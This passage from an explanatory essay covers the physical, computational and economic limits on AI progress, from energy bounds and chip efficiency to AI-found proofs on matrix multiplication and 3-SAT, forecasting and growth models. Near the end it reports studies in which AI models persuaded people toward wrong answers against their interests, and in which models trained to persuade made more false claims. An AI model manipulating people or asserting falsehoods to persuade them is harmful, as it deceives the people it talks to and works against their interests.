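where c is the speed of light, h is Planck's constant and mc² is the energy contained in the mass. For one kilogram, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. The MIT physicist Seth Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, notes that critics found faults in Bremermann's reasoning. He relies instead on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which gives a one-kilogram computer at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Adding components doesn't help, because if a million of them share the energy, each runs a millionth as fast. By comparison, all the AI chips that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 could together perform about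 2 × 10²² FLOP per second.

The Bekenstein bound, which Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981, limits how much information fits into a region of radius R that contains energy E:

bits ≤ 2π × R × E / (ħ × c × ln 2)

where ħ is h divided by 2π. One kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere could hold no more than about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and Lloyd's own estimate for a one-litre computer is about 2 × 10³¹. The trillion weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 4 × 10¹² bits.

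The speed of light matters more in practice. Light travels 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an Nvidia H100 chip, and takes about 6,000 cycles to cross a data centre one kilometre wide. In Lloyd's one-litre computer, a bit could flip roughly ten billion times before a signal crossed the machine. The parts of a very large or very fast computer therefore have to do most of their work without communicating with one another. Such a computer is suited to running many separate instances, but not to running a single chain of reasoning that needs the whole machine at every step.

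Nobody is likely to build a computer that runs at these limits. Lloyd's computer would have to convert all its mass into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd also considers a computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram. However, reading its memory once at a trillion bits per second would take about 300,000 years.

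### The brain and the chip

Nvidia's Rubin chip, now in full production, can perform 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ on 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much AI work. Nvidia puts 40,000 of these chips in a 100-megawatt site, so each one accounts for 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. A brain uses about 20 watts, and estimates of its computing power range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second.

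| | Joules per operation | Multiple of Landauer's minimum for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at room temperature | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |
| Brain, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 million |
| Rubin, 4-bit numbers | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 25 million |
| Brain, at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 70 million |
| Rubin, 16-bit numbers | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 220 million |

The 4-bit row is the better comparison. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that the brain's operations are also estimated to have around 4 bits of precision. One Rubin chip uses as much power as 125 brains and, at 4-bit precision, does as much raw arithmetic as 35 to 350 brains.

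People often contrast the 20-watt brain with data centres that use gigawatts, but this compares one person with a site that serves millions of people at once. The blog post *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress* takes the gap as a sign that current AI is a brute-force method that may be running into fundamental limits.

A fairer comparison is the energy a chip and a brain use for the same job. GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a skilled person an hour, at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. A Rubin chip running at a tenth of its theoretical 4-bit speed would use between 7 and 430 kilojoules to produce those tokens. The person's brain would use 72 kilojoules in the hour, so the chip would use between about a tenth and six times as much energy as the brain. This calculation leaves out training and the text that the model reads,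 and it applies only to tasks the model can do.

### How much more efficient could chips become?

Rubin's distance from Landauer's minimum suggests that chips could become millions of times more efficient. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher, Forethought, calls a rough research note, makes this calculation. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into 8, so it loses at least 8 bits, or about 10 with the intermediate steps. At Landauer's minimum, a chip could perform about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly three million times as many as chips did in early 2025.

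Ordinary chips can't get close to that. The surrounding heat would randomly flip a bit that held only Landauer's minimum energy, and Ho and colleagues estimate that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much. Each operation also switches many transistors. Even a very lean circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers switches about 30, and a practical chip might switch 3,000. Ho and colleagues' ranges imply that, for each operation, the switching alone would use between about 300 and a million times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

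The wires probably use even more energy than the transistors. Every signal has to charge a wire, and the energy this takes rises with the wire's length and with the square of the voltage. Halving the voltage would cut this energy to a quarter, but engineers can't keep lowering the voltage. Transistors run at about 0.7 volts today and in theory would still work at 0.036 volts. But at 0.036 volts, a transistor carries only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting mistakes would probably use up the energy saved.

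Combining these factors, Ho and colleagues estimate that ordinary chips could reach at most about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, though the real limit could easily be 40 or 1,000 times. A 200-fold limit would be about 180 times Rubin's efficiency at 16-bit precision, counting all the power Rubin's site uses.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) suggests how long this room for improvement might last. At 40 per cent a year, a 40-fold improvement takes about 11 years, a 200-fold one 16 years and a 1,000-fold one 20 years. The number of tokens produced per unit of energy can rise faster. Nvidia projects that Rubin will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the first Blackwell systems, partly because of faster memory and less precise arithmetic. But Nvidia sells these systems, and its figure is for a favourable case. Chip designers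 also can't reduce precision many more times, since 4 bits are already very few.

A different kind of computer might avoid Landauer's limit, which applies only to operations that lose information. If an AND gate outputs 0, for example, nobody can tell which of three possible inputs it received. A NOT gate loses nothing, because its output reveals its input. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do any calculation using only operations that lose no information, and in principle it could recover nearly all the energy it used. But it would still have to erase its errors. Ho and colleagues leave such machines out of their estimate because they would require a substantial redesign of today's chips.

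Energy also sets a floor on the price of computing. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free but no more efficient, computing would get only about 11 times cheaper. Any further drop would require cheaper electricity or more efficient chips.

### What has driven recent growth?

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, assuming that computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Chip performance per dollar has grown at close to the assumed rate, 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Most of that growth came in a single spurt after mid-2024, when buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

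Spending has recently grown by less than 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but computing power per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year, so spending has grown only about 1.7-fold. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports a similar rise of 77 per cent from 2025 for those four companies. If spending grew 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, effective compute would grow a little under eightfold a year.

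How fast algorithms improve is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing needed to train a model of fixed ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to 50-fold. Much of the gain may come from better training data. In distillation, for example, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the original's performance and took 3 per cent as much computing to train.

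Some of the gain may also depend on growth in computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI discusses, compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop too. But the experiments were tiny by current standards, and models improved in 2025 without much growth in the computing power used for training.

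In principle, algorithms may have the most room left to improve. Forethought estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations as they grow up and learn, a hundred thousand times fewer than a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP. That comparison is at least based on a learner that exists. Forethought also guesses that better data and better algorithms than the brain's could reduce the computation needed by a further factor of ten thousand to ten billion, but this is little more than speculation.

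### What could slow it down?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, concludes that growth in AI computing could continue until 2030. Training the largest models would then take about 1,000 times as much computing as it did in 2025, on machines costing roughly $200 billion. According to the report, the most credible reasons for a slowdown are a loss of confidence among investors, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or power.

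The world has enough electricity for AI data centres, which Epoch AI expects to use between about 1 and 2 per cent of it by 2030. The difficulty is supplying a gigawatt to one place within the two years it takes to build a gigawatt data centre. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computers could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would need about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity consumption of the United States. Over a much longer period, Forethought estimates that solar power on Earth could support about 300,000 times as much AI computing as in early 2025, even without more efficient chips.

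Advanced chips depend on a very narrow supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. New factories take years to complete. *AI in 2030* projects that the total capacity of leading AI chips will grow about 2.3-fold a year, while the computing used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold. Training can outgrow the supply for a while because the largest run uses only about 2.5 per cent of the world's AI chips. At those rates, a single run would need every chip in the world after five to seven years, unless runs became much longer.

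Memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data, should become less of a bottleneck, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's total memory bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year and its arithmetic capacity 3.4-fold. But a rack of 72 Rubin chips has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the Blackwell rack before it and 2.3 times the arithmetic capacity, so the newest chips hardly change the balance between the two. Genewein and colleagues warn that the links between thousands of chips can also leave the chips waiting for data.

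Developers may also run short of human writing to train models on later this decade. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models deteriorate when they train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output. But a developer can let a model work on a problem for a long time, keep only the good answers and train the next model on those, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games. This works best where a computer can check the answers, so a shortage of data should slow AI progress less in programming and mathematics than in work such as management.

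Money may run out first. If the four companies' spending grew 2.5-fold a year from $725 billion in 2026, it would reach about $28 trillion in 2030, nearly the size of the American economy. Even if it grew 77 per cent a year, it would reach about $7 trillion. Spending that much would require AI to earn several trillion dollars a year. *AI in 2030* argues that AI would be worth that much if it raised productivity across the whole economy, but the companies have to build the data centres before they know whether AI will do that.

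By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it doesn't mean $3 trillion of new chips in the next few years. Construction had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their businesses brought in.

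Investors became nervous soon afterwards. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Lower share prices make it harder to raise money for future chip orders, though they don't cancel existing ones.

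Local opposition is growing too. On November 3, American voters voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they sided against the industry almost every time. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Companies can build in other towns or countries, so these votes are more likely to delay the growth of computing than stop it.

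### If spending stopped growing

Even if spending on AI computing stayed at its 2026 level, the same money would buy more AI work each year as chips and algorithms improved. Genewein and colleagues multiply a 1.5-fold yearly gain from hardware by a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models, and round the result down to fourfold a year. At that rate, the cost of a fixed amount of AI work would fall by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, in ten years.

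A job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $240,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and just under $1,000 after ten. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. In 2036 it could buy the same amount of work, at the same quality, for about $48,000. An hour's worth of debugging by GPT-5, which cost between $1 and $10, would cost at most a thousandth of a cent after ten years.

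Recent prices have fallen even faster than this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance drops five- to tenfold a year. The rate varies a lot between tests. An earlier study that the paper cites found that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on another. Prices also fall when competing companies accept lower profits, but profits can't keep shrinking for a decade.

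The projection is very sensitive to progress in algorithms. If part of that progress depends on ever larger training runs, progress would slow once spending stopped growing. The table shows what would happen if algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, or not at all.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Total yearly gain | Gain after ten years | Cost in 2036 of a $1 billion job |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 1 million | $950 |
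| 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold | 3,300 | $300,000 |
| None | 1.5-fold | 58 | $17 million |

The projected 58-fold hardware gain is plausible, since it is well within Ho and colleagues' limit of about 200. Algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of about 18,000. GPT-5 probably used between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token. If all the savings came from shrinking the model, its successor would have to do the same work with between 3 and 16 million weights, far fewer than the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose text barely stayed on topic. If the successor also used a hundredth as many tokens, it could have between about 300 million and 1.6 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a phone. That might be possible, but the full millionfold gain looks much less certain than the first thousandfold, which takes only five years.

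Even a thousandfold gain would make today's AI work cheap enough for almost anyone to buy. Genewein and colleagues call this cognitive industrialisation, by analogy with how factories replaced handmade goods with cheap, standard products. They imagine people paying a few dollars for searches like the one that produced the Navier–Stokes proof, or for software projects that now need large budgets. This could happen even if the best models never improved again.

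It would matter less wherever people need the best model available. In cyber-defence, for example, cheaper AI helps attackers as well as defenders, and both might spend more to stay ahead. More advanced models might also need so much computing that they used up most of the savings.

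## What would stay out of reach for any reasoner?

There are some questions that no computer could answer, however powerful. Others would take longer than the age of the universe to answer, or depend on facts nobody can measure yet. Genewein and colleagues say that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or upload a human brain. Physics limits every computer, but better hardware wouldn't remove the limits set by logic, mathematics and the pace of experiments.

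### Questions that no program can settle

No computer program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. Suppose someone wrote a checker that could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, it loops forever, and if the checker predicts that it will loop forever, it stops. The checker is wrong either way. This is the idea behind Turing's proof, and it applies to a superintelligence running on a computer as much as to a laptop. But it rules out only a checker that works on every program. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and a more intelligent system could do so for more of them.

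In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a similar limit for mathematics. It applies to any set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, doesn't contradict itself, and allows a computer to check proofs. For any such set, Gödel showed how to build a statement about whole numbers that in effect means "these axioms cannot prove this statement". If the axioms proved it, they would contradict themselves, so they can't prove it, and it is therefore true. His second theorem is that such axioms can't prove that they are free of contradictions. Adding axioms doesn't remove the limit, because the larger set has unprovable truths of its own. One question the standard axioms can't settle is the continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite sets. But most famous problems don't seem to be like this, since AI systems settled hundreds of them in autumn 2026 with the standard axioms. The theorems give people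 no advantage over machines, because human proofs start from axioms too.

### The cost of multiplying matrices

Many problems have a solution that a computer can find, but only after some minimum amount of work. One example is multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which makes up most of the computing that language models do. The textbook way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes n multiplications for each of the n² entries in the answer, or n³ in total.

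In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The saving compounds, because a computer can split a large n-by-n matrix into four blocks, split each block into four again, and use his method at each step. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, so the total grows as n^2.81 (2 to the power 2.81 is about 7). By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It can't be lower than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

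In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that several mathematicians soon reached the same figure with their own proofs. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) also gives an explicit algorithm. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that no method has a lower exponent. The table shows what the exponents mean for multiplying a pair of million-by-million matrices, ignoring constant factors.

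| | Exponent | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | 3 | 10¹⁸ |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Writing down the answer | 2 | 10¹² |

By this count, the AI method takes about 30,000 times fewer operations than the textbook one and about five times fewer than the best human one. OpenAI's November paper also gives a minimum for every size of matrix, n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, which is about 16 trillion in this case. The Lean proof covers the exponent but not that exact minimum.

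Lower bounds are hard to prove because they have to rule out methods that nobody has thought of. Maier explains that the AI proof works by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could be used repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. Eventually the network would be smaller than another theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist. The best earlier lower bounds were only fixed multiples of n², such as 2.5n². Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

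None of this makes computers faster. The exponent describes how the work grows as matrices get larger and larger, and a method with a low exponent can have so much overhead that the textbook method is faster on any matrix that fits in memory.

AI has helped people reach the speed limit on another classic problem, finding the cheapest set of cables that connects every town on a map. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and that its main ideas came from an OpenAI model. Any method has to read the list of possible cables, so even a superintelligence could improve on this one only by a constant factor.

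### An assumed limit that turned out to be wrong

Computer scientists have proved few limits as firm as the one on matrices. For most hard problems they rely on assumptions, above all that P and NP are different. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains the central problem, 3-SAT, with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The task is to set all the switches so that every rule is obeyed. Ten switches can be set in about a thousand ways, and a few hundred in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe.

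A computer can check a proposed setting quickly, so 3-SAT is in NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size, such as n² or n³. A computer can quickly translate any problem in NP into 3-SAT, so if 3-SAT is in P, then every problem in NP is too. If a method for solving 3-SAT were fast in practice, a computer could use it to find any reasonably short proof and break most encryption. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, write that a solution to P versus NP would put everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets at risk. That would be true only if the solution showed that P equals NP and provided such a method. Most experts expect that P and NP differ, and a proof of that would not break any encryption.

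Trying every setting doubles the work for each extra switch, while the best methods known before October 2026 multiplied it by about 1.3. For 100 switches, those methods take about 4 × 10¹¹ steps instead of 10³⁰. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that no method can bring this factor arbitrarily close to 1. More exactly, there is some ε greater than 0 such that no method solves every 3-SAT problem with n switches in 2^(εn) steps. Researchers used the hypothesis to derive hundreds of limits on other problems.

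OpenAI announced on October 26, 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic published a separate refutation by a Claude model the next day, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both algorithms take about

2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n)) steps

where c is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below εn for every ε. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is about 0.9 for a billion switches and doesn't reach 0.1 until there are about 2^20,000.

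OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and check its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help. According to 许, Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one.

The algorithms are useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the better of OpenAI's two versions tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 switches and rules, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) used Claude models to improve Anthropic's version. In a favourable case, he cut the size at which it overtakes older methods from 2^33,858 rules to about 2^420. He also calculated that no algorithm with the same basic design could beat older methods on general 3-SAT problems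 below about 2^6,000 switches.

Even the theory has changed less than it first seemed. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a weaker assumption that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It rules out methods that take 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99, and the new algorithms are not that fast. Under this assumption, most of the old limits still hold with a tiny change. For example, ETH ruled out running times well below 2^√n for a version of 3-SAT drawn on a flat surface, and the older assumption still rules out 2^(n^0.49). *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the small saving from 3-SAT to any search in which a computer can check each guess.

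Still, within a month, matrix multiplication had turned out to be harder than many experts had expected, and 3-SAT slightly easier. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ dropped from 97 to 95 per cent after ETH was disproved. He raised it to 96 after Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture about the permanent, which is defined like the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs. Computers calculate determinants quickly, and the proofs show that no comparably short sequence of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

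P versus NP was still open in late November. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt in which 117 AI agents produced 457 small results that Lean accepted within about twenty hours. Maier saw no sign that the agents were any closer to an answer. Mathematicians have proved that three families of techniques can't settle the question, so more agents using those techniques would not help.

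### Perfect chess and good chess

A limit on perfect solutions may hardly matter if a good solution is enough. Chess, for example, has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. If every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 examined one position per operation, examining them all would take about 800 trillion years. Unless someone finds an enormous shortcut, nobody will ever know the best move in every position.

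But Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat any grandmaster. These programs look a limited number of moves ahead, ignore most possible moves and estimate how good the resulting positions are. They only have to play better than their opponent to win.

Engineers do something similar with NP-hard problems. Programs routinely solve 3-SAT problems from chip design with millions of true-or-false variables, because those problems have a structure that makes them easier. In 2006 researchers found the shortest possible route through 85,900 points in a microchip layout, although finding such routes is NP-hard in general. Limits like these apply to the worst cases, and most cases that arise in practice are easier.

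Worst-case limits matter more in encryption, where designers choose hard cases on purpose. If P and NP differ, these limits also apply to approximate answers, such as the teacher's split of feuding pupils. But for a typical school class, a good program might do much better than the guaranteed 87.8 per cent.

### How far ahead can anyone predict?

In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they change the outcome. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz noticed this in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation with 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run soon looked nothing like the original.

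If errors double every d days, a forecast stays useful for about

d × log₂(largest tolerable error / error at the start) days

If the error doubling time d is two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would allow ten more doublings, which adds only 20 days to the forecast. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow within hours and then spread to larger ones. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that measurements ten times as accurate would extend forecasts by up to five days, and they put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks (*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, 2019).

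AI has improved forecasts within that limit. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its GenCast model beat the leading European system on 97 per cent of the measures tested and produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. The limit may be less firm than meteorologists thought. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of another Google DeepMind model until its forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. However, they chose those conditions by working backwards from the weather that followed, which no forecaster can do in advance.

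Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. Nobody can predict how a bicycle will wobble a minute from now, but the rider stays upright by correcting each wobble as it comes. An AI system that couldn't predict a flood a month ahead could still help design better flood defences.

### Experiments take time

Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days.

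Part of the rest was paperwork and manufacturing, which better planning could have shortened. But the main trial gave 30,000 people two injections four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait until enough of them caught the disease to compare the vaccine with a placebo. Twice as many volunteers would have roughly halved the wait for infections, but not the four weeks between injections. Economic policy is even harder to test, because a change in interest rates can take more than a year to have its full effect, and a central bank can't run the same year again at a different rate.

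In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five factors that limit what extra intelligence can achieve:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people all respond at their own pace.
- **The need for data.** Where the facts are missing, thinking harder may not replace them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Even a very powerful AI system could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people and computers already can.
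- **Constraints from humans.** Many things would require breaking laws or harming people. Society has also held back technologies that worked, such as nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, such as laboratory tests that replace slow experiments on animals. He optimistically forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. That tenfold speed-up would be extraordinary, but it is small for a population of millions of geniuses who each think 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, because the remaining limits would still hold up most of their work.

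### Are people already near the ceiling?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think some of these limits are close to the human level. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. That September, they published a guide to the essay, in which they stressed that "normal" didn't mean mundane or predictable.

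In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI far surpasses people at chess, but they expect relatively few real-world tasks to be like that. They argue that in many other tasks, much of the error comes from chance, and trained people already make few avoidable mistakes. They make two testable predictions. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

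Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. The best possible forecast is 0.7, and its expected score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

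No amount of intelligence can improve on 0.21 without new information. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the best human teams are already close to such a floor.

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with superforecasters on the same kinds of question. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). The models had already passed the general public and were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have become far more capable since GPT-4.5, and the gap may have closed.

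If AI only matched the superforecasters' score, that wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who would expect progress to stop near there. They would be wrong if AI did much better, scoring 0.05 for example. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and people may be further from it on questions with little history to go on. In 2022 superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. One surprise proves little, but a better forecaster could probably have given a higher probability.

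The condition about tools also makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team may use an AI model, it can match any AI forecaster by copying its answers. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting their human experts to the technology of 2010.

AI compared well with people at persuasion even before the current models. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4's political messages rivalled those of human persuasion experts and were more persuasive on some issues. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while a persuader argued for a particular answer. People chose that answer about 68 per cent of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 60 per cent when it was a person who earned a bonus for succeeding.

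Some of the answers that the persuaders argued for were wrong, and quiz-takers earned money for being right, so the model did persuade people to act against their interests. But those people didn't know they were doing so, and losing a few cents on a quiz question is very different from giving up their savings. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that participants in most persuasion experiments have little or nothing to lose is still fair. The human persuaders were also ordinary members of the public.

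There is some evidence that increasing training computing brings diminishing returns in persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Ten times as much training computing made a model only about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade helped much more, making it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the more persuasive models also made more false claims.

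These results are more consistent with a limit on how much one conversation can persuade someone than with an AI system that can talk anyone into anything. But a company with enough chips could hold a separate conversation with every voter in a country, while a human expert can hold only a few a day. Similarly, a team of superforecasters might spend a week on a few dozen questions, while AI instances that were only as good could answer a million.

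## What would a vast AI workforce do to the economy and to power?

Even if AI instances never became better than a competent professional, the economy would change once employers could buy their work in any quantity. A firm could double its AI engineers just by renting twice as many chips, whereas to double its human engineers it has to find people who each took more than twenty years to raise and educate. Economists who have studied what this would do to growth and wages disagree mainly about how much work would still need people.

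### Labour that can be copied

For most of history, better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas, including ideas for better farming. This loop sped up growth over the centuries. It broke down around 1900, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) that AI could restore the loop, because a country could add AI workers, unlike human ones, by spending its profits on more chips.

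Suppose AI can do all work, including physical work, and a country doubles its stock of machines and AI workers. With the same technology, output doubles, and research effort doubles too. Erdil and Besiroglu use Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, which implies that doubling research effort eventually makes technology about 25 per cent better. Output therefore rises to about two and a half times its original level, and the country can expand by more next time.

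Growth could be very fast even if technology stood still. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30 per cent a year, which would double it in under three years. In their model without technical progress, this happens if

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. If s is 20 per cent, an AI worker can cost at most about $15,000. That happens to be their estimate of the actual cost, which assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the true figure were ten times higher, the economy would have to save everything it produced. They put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even, and think regulation could prevent it.

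Natural resources would slow this growth but might not stop it. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which machines can build more machines but nobody can make more land. In the long run,

growth rate = rate of technical progress ÷ share of income that goes to inputs nobody can add to

The inputs that people cannot manufacture today are mainly labour and land, which together earn about two thirds of income. With technical progress of 1 per cent a year, output grows 1.5 per cent a year. If robots could replace labour and land earned 5 per cent of income, the same technical progress would make output grow 20 per cent a year. In Korinek's account, land was the scarce input in farming societies and labour is the scarce input in industrial ones, but AI would let people manufacture labour.

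### Weak links

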